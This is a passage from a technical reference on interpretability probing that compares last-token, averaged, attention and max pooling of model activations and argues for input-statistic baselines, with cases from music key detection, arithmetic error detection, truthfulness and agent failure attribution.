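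A weighted score is not comparable with Aria's plain accuracy of 65.5%, because it gives partial credit for some wrong keys. A system that always named the relative of the true key would score 0.3 with no correct answers. Guessing uniformly among 24 keys yields about 0.08 to 0.10, depending on whether errors of a fifth earn credit in one direction or both. If 18% of Aria's test bars were relative errors, partial credit for them alone would add more than five points.

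### A class token against an average

*Emergent Musical Properties of a Transformer under Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of reading key from one audio model, ViT-1D, a small transformer with 12 blocks and 5.3 million parameters. The model takes four seconds of audio as a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Each of the 126 time frames becomes one token, and a class token goes in front. The model has no causal mask, so every token can use information from the whole excerpt.

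The team trained ViT-1D by contrastive learning, using two separate excerpts from each piece. The loss rewarded similar class tokens for excerpts from the same piece and penalised similar class tokens for excerpts from different pieces. It applied only to the class token. The team did not shift the pitch of the audio, a common step in contrastive training that makes a model less sensitive to key.

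They then froze the model and trained linear probes on FMAKv2, a collection of 5,489 songs from several genres, setting aside a tenth for validation. They tested the probes on GiantSteps, which contains 604 electronic dance tracks. The probe on the class token had a weighted key score of 0.509, while the probe on the average of all tokens, including the class token, scored 0.622.

The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test tracks, since the standard error of a score on 604 tracks is at most about 0.02. Probe size does not explain it either, because both probes take vectors of 192 numbers as input. Kong and colleagues infer that the other tokens hold information that the class token does not fully capture.

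The class token starts as a set of learned numbers plus the average of all the frame tokens, so the averaged evidence about key was available to it from the start. After twelve blocks of processing, key was still less readable from the class token than from the average of the outputs. The training goal may explain this. Two excerpts from one track usually share a key, but they also share instruments and production style, which may do more to distinguish the track from others. If other features already identify the track, training does little to keep key readable in the class token.

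The higher score for the average does not show that ViT-1D computed the key. The average of the frames resembles a histogram of sound energy by frequency, and much of that information can remain in the last layer. With random weights, ViT-1D scored 0.487, only slightly below the trained class token. Training raised the score to 0.622, and joining the tokens from layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 into one vector raised it to 0.639. The paper interprets the gain from joining layers as a sign that earlier layers contribute to harmonic tasks.

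A single token can do much better when its training objective involves pitch. In *Multi-Class-Token Transformer for Multitask Self-supervised Music Information Retrieval*, Kong, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) trained one model so that transposing the audio produced a matching rotation of twelve output numbers. A linear probe on its class token scored 0.733 on the same test set, compared with 0.577 for a contrastively trained class token in the same study.

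These two models differed in more than their training goal. The one with the higher score received a spectrogram with one frequency band per semitone, and its class token started from the average frame. That average is close to a pitch histogram with the octaves kept apart, so some of the gain may come from the input. Still, the result shows that averaging the outputs is not always the best way to find key, since a token trained to summarise pitch can do better than the averaged outputs of a model trained for something else.

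### The same features, different mistakes

In *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection*, Yonay, Hammond and Yang (2026) probed Myna, a contrastive model that learns by matching copies of the same audio with different parts hidden. Myna, like ViT-1D, trains without pitch shifting. They froze the model and trained a linear classifier with 9,240 parameters on its vectors from windows of about six seconds. For training, they used 1,486 dance-music previews, transposed by up to six semitones in either direction. At test time, they averaged the predictions from all the windows of a track. They did not compare ways of pooling.

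The linear probe had a weighted score of 73.0 out of 100 on GiantSteps, and a small neural network on the same features reached 75.9. These scores are not directly comparable with those for ViT-1D, because Yonay and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same genre as the test set. Such choices can have a large effect. For a 95-million-parameter version of MERT, another audio model, Yonay and colleagues obtained 73.0 out of 100 with a small neural network, while Kong and colleagues obtained 0.527 out of 1 with a linear probe on the last layer, trained on songs from many genres.

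Yonay and colleagues also break the score down by type of error. On GiantSteps, the linear probe was fully correct on 67.9% of tracks. Fifth errors made up 5.0%, relative errors 5.6%, parallel errors 4.8% and other errors 16.7%. The formula turns these figures into the weighted score:

67.9 + 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 73.0

On dance music, relative errors barely outnumber parallel ones. On McGill Billboard, a collection of chart songs from 1958 to 1991, a linear probe on the same model made relative errors on 7.8% of songs and parallel errors on 2.0%. These percentages match a test set of 154 songs, so the difference is between 12 songs and 3. Even so, the model's weights were the same in both cases, and only the music, the window length and the newly trained probe differed. Which keys a probe confuses depends partly on the corpus. This bears on the claim about Aria's geometry,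 because Bach chorales are a single, rather uniform corpus.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to compare last-token reading with averaging for key in one autoregressive music model. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*. They studied MusicGen, a text-to-audio model, using probes more flexible than linear ones. On real music, they identified the key with 67.5% accuracy from averaged activations but did not report a last-token score. On synthetic clips of scales, averaging reached 95.6% accuracy and last-token reading 54.6%. The task there was to name the type of scale regardless of its starting note, so it resembles identifying mode more than key. Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), who created those clips for *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, used only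 averages.

For Aria, the experiment would be simple. At each bar line, one probe would read the last token and another the average of all tokens up to that point, so that both cover the same music and have the same label. The expected curves depend on what the activations contain:

| What the activations contain | Averaged probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only a record of the notes | High at layer 0, then roughly flat | Low at layer 0, rising once attention copies the record, and not clearly above the average |
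| A home key computed by the model | High at layer 0, with a further rise in the layers that compute the key | Low until the key reaches this position, then close to the average or above it |
| An estimate of the current key | High at layer 0, with some further rise if most of the piece stays in the home key | Rises late but misses the home key in bars that have moved elsewhere |

Aria's published curve fits both explanations in which the model computes a key. It would fit the explanation that the model only records the notes only if attention copied that record late or if the early copy were hard to read. The curve for averaged activations would help decide between these explanations. If it were already near its maximum at layer 0, Aria's later layers would add little to what the notes provide. If it rose from layer 10 along with the last-token curve, the gain would be hard to attribute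 to counting.

Mode could be a clearer test than key. In chorales transposed to all twelve tonics, an averaged probe should score much closer to 50% at layer 0. A rise around layers 8 and 9, where the last-token probe peaks, would then be strong evidence that Aria had combined the notes in a way that counting them cannot.

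## Last token against averaging on the same text and audio

No one has published this comparison for key in a music model, but several teams have made it for other labels. Each team ran one frozen model on one set of inputs and compared ways of pooling the activations. In the clearest case, the pooling method hardly affected the best score but completely changed how scores varied across layers.

### Equal peaks, different curves

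Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect whether a language model is working from a wrong intermediate result. They generated 500 arithmetic word problems of two to four steps. In the clean version, the conversation already contains a correct answer to the first step. In the corrupted version, that answer is wrong, but the question and the next prompt are the same. The label, clean or corrupted, applies to the whole prompt, but the evidence for it is in a few tokens.

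There were five types of error: a result that is one too high, a wrong operation (such as adding instead of multiplying), a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage subtracted from 100. At every layer, the team trained one logistic probe on the last token of the prompt and another on the average over all its tokens. Their layer 0 is the embedding layer, as in this reference. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 36 layers:

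| Layer | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.500 | about 0.91 |
| 1 | about 0.89 | not reported |
| 27 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

The last-token probe suggests that information about the error appears in the first block, but the averaged probe can decode most of it before that block. The bottom row alone would suggest that pooling makes no difference.

The score is exactly 0.500 because the clean and corrupted versions of a problem end with the same prompt and therefore the same token. A probe given only that token's embedding must produce the same output for both versions.

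Goel and colleagues explain the 0.91 by saying that averaging includes information from tokens after the wrong answer, where the network has already processed the error. This can't be right for the embedding layer, because a token's embedding is the same whatever comes before it.

Token counts explain the score better. As shown earlier, the layer-0 average is a tally of the tokens in the prompt, and the errors change that tally. A result ten times too large has an extra digit, and a unit error replaces "minutes" with "hours". The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label by construction.

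They also plotted how the probe's score changes as more tokens enter the average, using three clean and three corrupted examples. In the corrupted ones, the score crossed the detection threshold once the wrong value entered the average, and then stayed above it. They present this as the mechanism behind the high layer-0 score. However, a token tally could behave the same way, since a token stays in the average once it enters, although its share shrinks. The plots also come from the layer where averaging worked best, not from layer 0.

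The last-token score at layer 1 fits the same account. If attention in the first block mostly copied an average of the earlier embeddings to the final position, the score should be close to the layer-0 average's 0.91, and it is 0.89. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the jump comes from an attention head that detects inconsistent tokens or from an MLP, but simple copying could also explain it. The score of 0.500 at layer 0 shows that the identity of the *last* token is uninformative. Goel and colleagues argue that it also shows the signal comes from computation rather than token identity, but the first block may have copied in the identities of earlier tokens.

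The averaged probe ranks about 9% of clean-corrupted pairs wrongly at layer 0 and 1.4% at layer 27, so the later layers do add something. The team also trained probes on four error types and tested them on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and held-out type, which would be surprising if the probes had only learned the digits or units typical of each error. They ran this test only at the best layers. Repeating it on the layer-0 average would show whether the 0.91 depends on such cues.

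The highest-scoring layer is not a reliable guide to the location of the error signal either. For last-token reading in Qwen2.5-3B, the paper gives layer 22 as the best in its main results, layer 26 in a cross-validation check and layer 27 in the pooling comparison, with AUROCs between 0.991 and 0.995. With scores this close, small differences between runs can move the peak by several layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, last-token reading peaked at layer 15 of 32, but the best combination in the cross-validation check was averaging at layer 31, so one could place the error signal halfway up the model or near the top depending on the pooling. Yet across the five model variants tested, the peak scores for last-token reading and averaging differed by at most 0.005, and neither method was consistently ahead.

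Anyone who claims that a property emerges at a certain layer should therefore state which token positions the probe read. With averaging, the curve's starting point depends on how well the token counts predict the label. With last-token reading, the curve starts at chance whenever the final token is uninformative, so it will almost certainly rise early, once attention starts to move information. The late rise in Aria's key curve is harder to explain this way.

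### Truthfulness and sentiment

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared pooling methods for two labels, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and the sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. The paper is mainly about whether the directions that probes find can also steer a model, but an appendix tests the reading position.

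They computed each probe's direction directly, instead of training it step by step, by taking the difference between the average activations of the two classes and adjusting for how much activations vary within each class. A setting λ controls the strength of the adjustment. They estimated the directions on half of the data, chose λ on a quarter and compared the pooling methods on the remaining quarter. For TruthfulQA, they pooled only the tokens of the answer.

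| Label | Model | Last token | Change with averaging | Change with maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

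Averaging lowered the AUROC for truthfulness in all three models. The loss was statistically significant in LLaMA and Gemma but not in Qwen. In LLaMA, averaging raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 4.3% to 5.9%, an increase of more than a third. For sentiment, averaging did slightly better each time, but none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because the evidence is spread through the whole review. For truthfulness, the evidence may come only at the end, as in the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which becomes false at its last word. The causal mask prevents the activations at earlier words from depending on the last one, but averaging gives them all the same weight. Averaging over the question as well would probably have lowered the score further.

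Sentiment is also easier to guess from word counts than truthfulness is, and averaging preserves those counts. The pooling comparison covers only one layer in each model, about 44% of the way up, so the two methods' layer curves could still differ as much as they do for corrupted arithmetic.

The large losses under the maximum are weak evidence about that method in general, because the researchers reused the direction they had estimated from last tokens. They applied it to every token and kept the highest score. For averaging, they estimated a new direction from averaged activations. They point out that activations in the middle of a text have different class means from those at the last token, so a direction fitted to last tokens may not suit mid-text activations.

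### Averaging over text the model wrote

Both of these studies gave the model a text to read, whereas Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, averaged activations over text the model generated itself. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded the final-layer activations for the first 128 tokens of its response.

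They measured whether the language model and the vision model DINOv2 represent the same scenes as similar, without training a probe. The language model provides one vector per caption, and DINOv2 provides one per image. Each set of vectors yields a table of similarities between all pairs of scenes, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables. In the version used here, unrelated tables score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

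The average over the generated tokens scored 0.411, while the best single position scored 0.291. Taking the maximum of each entry scored 0.351, and an average with weights derived from the model's attention scored 0.293. Wang and colleagues conclude that different parts of a response hold complementary information. They also averaged the first, middle and final thirds of each response separately and mixed the three vectors in different proportions. Mixtures scored higher than any one third.

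Averaging over the caption prompt did not help. The average scored 0.184, about the same as the better tokens near the end of the prompt. The paper's explanation is that early prompt tokens cannot attend to later ones, so including them dilutes the average. The gap between 0.184 and 0.411 may overstate the benefit of generation, because the comparison uses the final layer and prompt activations match the images best at intermediate layers.

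The generated text also contains words that the caption lacks. For a caption about the Poolbeg generating station, Qwen wrote that the station is in Dublin and probably burned gas. An average over this response includes the activations for those words, so it can place the scene near other power stations or other Irish scenes. When the researchers shuffled the generated tokens and ran them through the model again, alignment fell but stayed above chance. At least part of the match therefore doesn't depend on the original word order, which is consistent with an effect of word counts. Averaging the layer-0 embeddings of the same responses would show how much of the match word counts explain.

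The position of a single-token reading matters a great deal here. On a separate retrieval test, the last generated token did worse than any other choice, including the last token of the caption. Generation stops at 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, so there is no reason to expect the last activation to summarise the scene. Alignment also varied with what the model was writing. Inserting the stock phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a response clearly raised alignment before the model had described any of the scene.

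### Finding the step where an agent failed

When an AI agent fails at a task, developers want to know which step, such as writing a message or calling a tool, caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, represent each step by one vector. To get it, they run the record of the task up to that step through a language model and average the activations over the step's tokens.

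They compute their error score without training a probe. They collect the vectors for all steps in a set of failed runs, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions along which these vectors lie, and select a band of those directions. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so the directions mainly reflect normal steps, and a step whose vector has only a small component along the band gets a high error score. They use labelled examples only to choose settings such as the layer and the band.

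The table gives the percentage of runs in which the step that caused the failure scored highest. Who&When and TraceElephant are collections of failed runs, each with two parts.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B, last token | Qwen3.5-9B, average | DeepSeek-8B, last token | DeepSeek-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 29.10 | 39.15 | 29.10 | 38.62 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 22.99 | 33.33 | 22.99 | 28.74 |
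| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 24.03 | 33.33 | 24.81 | 40.31 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 21.01 | 21.01 | 24.64 | 29.71 |

Averaging outperformed the last token in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the eighth. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues argue that the evidence is in the step as a whole, while the activation at its final token mostly reflects what comes next. In their setup, the step is at the end of the input, so what comes next may be little more than the end of the message.

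The size of the advantage is less certain. The first benchmark has 126 runs, half of them in each test set, so ten percentage points correspond to about six runs per test set. The comparison may also favour averaging, because the ablations change one setting at a time from a configuration tuned with averaged vectors. The last-token version therefore apparently used a layer and a band chosen for averaging.

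Step length is another possible confound. The score depends on the norm of the vector, and the norm of an average tends to shrink as more tokens enter it, so a long step could look like an error just because it is long. The researchers tested for this by scaling all vectors to the same norm and selecting a new band. On the first benchmark, accuracy with Qwen fell from 39.15% to 35.45%, still above the last-token result. In other combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by as much as 13 points, so length or another feature tied to the norm may account for some of the advantage there. Simply choosing the longest step was right only 8% to 20% of the time.

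### Learning which positions to read

Attention pooling can do worse than averaging on new data, even though it learns its own weights and includes averaging as a special case. The best possible attention probe is only guaranteed to do at least as well as an averaged one on its training data.

Input length is one reason. Suppose q gives one suspicious token a score of 6 and every other token a score of 0. In a 200-token prompt, the suspicious token gets a weight of

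e⁶ / (e⁶ + 199) = 0.67

In a 10,000-token prompt, its weight is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9,999) = 0.04

This is far more than the 0.0001 that plain averaging would give it, but a threshold that worked for short prompts may no longer catch the request. Long prompts can also cause false alarms, because they contain more harmless tokens that might receive a high weight.

Kramár and colleagues faced this problem with Gemini. They trained their probes on short prompts because they found that training on long ones cost more than ten times as much for similar results. On long inputs, attention probes flagged too many harmless prompts. Their MultiMax probe replaces the attention probe's weighted average with a maximum, which long inputs do not dilute. It takes the highest score that each of several learned vectors gives to any position, and adds up these maxima. It generalised better to long prompts than a probe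 that applied a small MLP and then averaged over positions.

They also found that non-linear probes trained from different random starting points varied considerably. They took advantage of this by training many and keeping the ones that did best on validation data. A single training run per method is therefore not enough to compare pooling methods. A plain averaged linear probe avoids the problem because its training is convex.

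An audio recording often has several labels, and each may depend on a different moment. In *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues compared pooling methods across 13 datasets and six spectrogram-based audio models. They argue that reducing a recording to a single class token discards information about short, scattered sounds. The models' original training rewards a good summary of the whole clip, whereas the test labels depend on local events.

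On one of the datasets, the better method depended on the model. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* reports that for the model EAT, a linear probe on the class-token input scored 17.29 and a form of attention pooling scored 26.11. For BEATs, the class-token input scored higher, at 24.71 against 21.86. Attention pooling was ahead for five of the six models, though for one of them by less than half a point.

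Rauch and colleagues propose a method that learns a set of prototypes, reference vectors that it compares with the tokens, and gathers evidence separately for each class. If a clip contains a dog bark at the start and a siren at the end, the method can use a different part of the clip for each class. With a single set of attention weights, the two sounds would have to share the weight in one average. The researchers report that their method clearly outperforms both linear and attention probes.

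### When rounding hides the signal

Rounding error alone can also make an averaged probe fail. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports an averaged probe that stayed near chance because of low-precision rounding until it was rerun in float32, a more precise number format.

Many language models run in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 256 is 258. If software adds up a thousand ones and rounds the running total to bfloat16 after each addition, the total stays at 256 once it gets there, because 257 rounds back down. The average is then 0.256 instead of 1. In float32, the same sum is exact.

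Rounding can erase a signal even when only the final average is rounded. Suppose one informative token in a 500-token prompt changes an entry of its own activation by 5, which shifts that entry's average by 0.01. If the average is around 3, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, so the shift can disappear. Last-token reading is less prone to this because it does not divide the signal by prompt length.

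The model itself can run in bfloat16, as it did for Goel and colleagues, whose averaged probes worked well. The safe procedure is to convert the activations to float32 before summing them and to keep the average in float32. If an averaged probe scores near chance while probes on single positions score well, the number format is a sensible first thing to check.

### Where the evidence sits

The best pooling method depends on where the evidence is in the activations. Averaging did well when the evidence was spread through the sequence, as in reviews, generated descriptions and agent steps. Max pooling worked better for a brief attack in a long prompt. Using the last token had a small advantage for truthfulness, where the activations can reflect whether an answer is true only after the model has processed most of it.

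Attention can move evidence between positions, so where the evidence appears in the input does not determine whether the last token or an average works better. In the arithmetic problems, the wrong answer occupied a few tokens in the middle of the prompt, yet in the upper layers a probe could detect it almost perfectly from the last token. Researchers can check for this by training probes on separate parts of the sequence and on mixtures of them, much as Wang and colleagues did with thirds of a response. If the final position does as well as any mixture, attention has probably collected the evidence there, whereas better results from mixtures mean that different positions still hold different parts of it.

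For musical key, averaging will probably score higher than using the last token. To measure how much the model contributes to that score, we first need to know how well note counts alone predict the key.

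## Baselines built from input statistics

An input baseline shows how much of a probe's score simple statistics of the input can explain. A probe that identifies the key of 65% of chorales is weak evidence that the model computed anything if note counts alone identify 60%. If note counts identify only 30%, the same probe must be using information other than note counts.

### Making the comparison fair

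The probe and the baseline should use the same training pieces, the same test pieces and the same stretch of input. A histogram of the whole chorale would use more evidence than a probe that reads the end of bar 5, and could beat the probe for that reason alone.

Unequal tuning can also bias the comparison. With a 32-layer model, the experimenter can try 32 different inputs to the probe, but a histogram provides only one input to the baseline. The experimenter should therefore tune the baseline about as thoroughly as the probe, including the penalty on large weights and any rescaling of the inputs. If the experimenter transposes the training pieces to get more data for the probe, the baseline should be trained on the transposed pieces too.

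The baseline should normally use the same type of classifier as the probe, so that only the inputs differ. If a linear probe for mode beats a linear baseline, the model has made the mode easier to extract with a linear classifier. The model may still have used only note counts, because a small neural network could extract the mode from pitch-class shares even where, as shown earlier, a weighted sum cannot. Testing whether the model went beyond note counts therefore also requires a non-linear baseline.

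### From the most common key to pairs of chords

For key, the baselines form a ladder on which each step adds information:

| Baseline | Numbers per piece | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Most common key | 0 | The music |
| Final note | 12 | Everything before the end |
| Pitch-class histogram | 12 | Order, duration and octave |
| Duration-weighted histogram | 12 | Order and octave |
| Counts of neighbouring notes | 144 | Octave and longer patterns |

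Duration weighting can help because long notes often belong to the main chords of a key. In "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the last note of each line, a G and then a C, lasts twice as long as the others. Weighting by duration raises the shares of C and G from 0.21 to 0.25 each and increases C major's lead over F major under Temperley's profiles from 0.11 to 0.19. Aria's layer-0 average does not contain this weighting. If a probe at a later layer matched the duration-weighted histogram and beat the plain one, that would suggest that Aria had linked notes to their lengths.

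Counts of neighbouring pairs capture the order of notes, since F sharp followed by G is a different pair from G followed by F sharp. With 144 pairs and 18 keys, the classifier has about 2,600 weights. Aria's probes had 3,176 training examples, so this baseline would need a fairly strong penalty on large weights.

Quinn's key-finder uses pairs of chords, which can carry information that a histogram misses. One common pair in Bach's chorales is a G major chord with an added F, followed by a C major chord. When G is in the bass of the first chord, C is the tonic of the chorale in more than half of cases. When B is in the bass, the pair is much less informative about the tonic. Quinn attributes this to its frequent use in passages that visit other keys. Both versions contain the same pitch classes, so a histogram does not distinguish them.

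A pair that occurs once in the training data would seem to predict the tonic with certainty, so Quinn adds 1 to every count before turning counts into probabilities. A pair seen once then gives 2/13, or 15.4%, to the position where it occurred and 7.7% to each of the other eleven.

Quinn did not test a histogram on the same 35 chorales, so note counts might also have succeeded. The type of a chord pair and its first bass note together determine every pitch class in the pair, so the program can benefit from pitch content indirectly. The perfect score also depends on a musical judgement about three test chorales in the Phrygian mode, for which the program chose a tonic other than the final melody note. Quinn counts these answers as correct because Bach ends such chorales on a chord that is not the home chord. Under the rule used to label the training data, the score would be 32 out of 35. The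 result still shows that order and bass notes hold a great deal of information about key, so a claim that a model has analysed the harmony of chorales should be tested against a chord-pair baseline as well as a histogram.

### Jukebox against chroma

In *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021) compared the music generator Jukebox with input baselines on key detection. Jukebox turns audio into about 345 codes per second and predicts the next code with a 72-layer transformer. They averaged the activations of layer 36 over time, which gave 4,800 numbers per clip.

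One baseline used chroma, which measures how much sound energy falls in each pitch class at each moment. Averaged over time, chroma is the audio counterpart of a pitch-class histogram. Another used MFCCs, which describe the rough shape of the sound spectrum and mostly reflect timbre. Both baselines used the mean and standard deviation over time of the features, their frame-to-frame changes, and the changes in those changes. For chroma, this gives 72 numbers.

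The classifiers trained on one collection of dance tracks and were tested on GiantSteps, the set of 604 tracks described earlier. The team cut the two-minute clips into 30-second windows and combined the predictions for each clip. Every type of input got the same search over 216 settings, which included a choice between a linear classifier and a small neural network. These are the weighted key scores, out of 100:

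| Input to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| None (always answering F minor) | 15.0 |
| MFCCs | 14.6 |
| Two models trained to predict tags such as genre | 12.8 and 13.1 |
| A contrastive model trained on transposed audio | 14.9 |
| Chroma | 56.5 |
| Jukebox | 66.7 |

Jukebox scores 51.7 points above the constant answer, and chroma alone achieves 41.5 of those points, or about four fifths. The remaining 10.2 points are too large a difference to be explained by the choice of test tracks. The number of inputs alone cannot explain it either, because one of the tagging models supplied 4,194 numbers per window and did no better than the constant answer.

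It is less clear whether those 10 points reflect harmony, because Jukebox may just record the notes more accurately than chroma does. In chroma, the overtones of a sounding C add energy to G and E, and drums spread energy over all twelve pitch classes. A baseline using a note histogram from an accurate transcript of the same tracks would test this. Beating a baseline rules out only the statistics in that baseline, which here came from averaged chroma.

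The chroma baseline could probably have been stronger, too. The two collections contain 1,763 tracks, which leaves about 1,159 for training and validation, and the classifier had to learn each of the 24 keys separately. Transposing the training tracks to all twelve tonics would make every major track a training example for every major key.

The linear probe on Myna, a later model, scored 73.0 on the same test set, but it was trained with transposed clips. These clips might also raise chroma's earlier score of 56.5, so the difference between the two scores does not measure Myna's contribution alone.

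### Hand-made features match MusicGen

Wei and colleagues ran a broader comparison with SynTheory, a collection of computer-generated clips for seven tasks, such as naming a note or a type of scale. None of the tasks involves identifying the key. They used four seconds of each clip and averaged the activations of Jukebox and three sizes of MusicGen over time. Their baselines were chroma, MFCCs, a mel spectrogram (energy by frequency) and all three combined.

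The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks and the average over all seven. The average uses R² (the share of variance explained) for tempo, one of the other three tasks.

| Input | Notes | Scales | Chord types | Chord progressions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| MusicGen small | 0.897 | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen medium | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.989 | 0.870 | 0.914 |
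| MusicGen large | 0.866 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| MusicGen's audio codec | 0.729 | 0.383 | 0.879 | 0.330 | 0.701 |
| Chroma | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.869 | 0.878 |
| Combined features | 0.941 | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.868 | 0.936 |

The combined hand-made features beat the medium and large versions of MusicGen on average, and chroma alone beats every version of MusicGen on notes, scales and chord types. The high probe scores on those tasks are therefore no evidence that MusicGen computed anything about music theory, though they do not show that it lacks such knowledge either. MusicGen might represent chord types and rely on them when it generates music, but a probe cannot show this on clips where chroma is right 99% of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that harder tests should use concepts that hand-made features do not easily capture.

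The codec row shows that an audio model's own input format is not a sufficient baseline. The codec is a separate network that compresses the audio before MusicGen's transformer processes it. Averages of its output identified only 38% of the scales, against 95% for the small transformer. With the codec as the only baseline, the transformer would seem to have computed the scales almost by itself. But chroma reached 99% on the same audio. The transformer made the scales easier to read than they were in the codec's output, but it may have done little more than recover which notes were sounding.

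Jukebox gained more over the combined features on chord progressions than on any other tonal task, but part of that gain may not come from harmony. Two of the 19 progressions have the same four chords in the same order (A minor, F, C, G), one labelled as C major and the other as A minor. Both occur in all twelve transpositions, so every clip in one class has a counterpart in the other with the same chords. If the paired clips sounded identical, a classifier could get only half of the clips in these two classes right, and its overall accuracy could not exceed about 18/19, or 94.7%. Jukebox scored 97.1%, so the paired clips must differ in some way, probably in the octave of the notes. Chroma discards octaves, so it could not use that difference.

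Wei and colleagues searched for good settings for each baseline, but used one fixed configuration for the language models and then picked the best layer for each task. That configuration was a small neural network, so these are not linear probes. They don't mention grouping clips by instrument or transposition when they split the data, so a test clip may have a near copy in the training set that differs only in the instrument. This would make the tasks easier for every input.

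### Where the labels come from

A histogram baseline has a built-in advantage if a program assigned the key labels by matching histograms to profiles. Suppose such a program labels 1,000 chorales and its labels match those of expert musicians on 800. Because the program is itself a linear classifier on the histogram, as shown earlier, a baseline of the same form can learn to copy it, including its 200 mistakes, and score close to 100%. A probe that recovered the musicians' key perfectly would score 80%, below the baseline, because 200 of the labels are wrong.

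The labels in the two audio studies do not appear to have this problem. In SynTheory, the program that generated each clip also set its label. Wei and colleagues report that the GiantSteps labels come from Beatport, an online shop for dance music. The title of the paper that introduced these labels describes the data as "annotated from user corrections". If users were correcting keys that software had assigned, the collection would contain an unusually high share of tracks on which key-finding software fails, which would put chroma at a disadvantage.

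For Bach's chorales, each simple labelling rule favours a particular baseline. With Quinn's labels, a classifier given only the last melody note would always get the tonic right. Mode is harder to label because Bach tends to end minor chorales on a major chord, so a rule based on the final chord would label many of them major. Quinn did not try to predict mode, and notes that doing so would require labelling by hand or some use of pitch-class profiles, though labels made with profiles would again favour the histogram.

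Any histogram baseline for Aria also requires first checking how the chorale labels were made. A histogram that matched the probe's 65.5% would count against the claim that Aria computed the key if the labels came from expert analysis, but it would mean very little if they came from profile matching.

### Word counts and misleading queries

Baselines for text also range from simple to complex. The simplest always predicts the most common label, and the next uses only text length. A bag of words counts each word and ignores order, usually giving less weight to words that occur in most texts. N-grams add short sequences, such as "not good", and sometimes fragments of words. The most complex baseline is a sentence embedding, a vector that a different model computes for the whole text.

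An embedding differs from simple input statistics because it comes from a network that has already processed the input. If an embedding baseline performs as well as the probe, the property may still be sophisticated. The match would show only that the property is not specific to the model under study.

Such baselines are still needed when a probe uses a deep layer or the last token. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many words but had a different meaning. A model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Errors caused by shared words became less common in later layers but persisted throughout the models, with both averaged and last-token vectors. Last-token vectors did consistently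 worse on one of the two datasets.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested probes against three of these text baselines. They asked whether a language model's activations show what a user's request requires before the model starts to answer. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. For each label, they trained a linear probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, using 1,600 requests, and chose the layer using validation data. They trained the baselines on the same requests.

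The team also wrote 220 deceptive requests, each worded to point to the wrong answer for one label. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and for the baselines. Random guessing would get all three labels right 12.5% of the time on the main test.

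| Test | Probe | Bag of words | N-grams | Sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests, all three labels right | 94.02 | 83.26 | 85.98 | 84.13 |
| 220 deceptive requests, targeted label right | 79.09 | 61.82 | 62.27 | 62.27 |
| 220 deceptive requests, all three labels right | 60.45 | 38.64 | 35.91 | 37.27 |

On ordinary requests, a classifier that uses only word counts scores within 11 points of the probe. One reason is that the labelling rule for changes in the world depends on the verbs in the request, which such a classifier can easily learn. For example, the rule counts "Find a hotel" as only looking something up, even if the user plainly wants to book.

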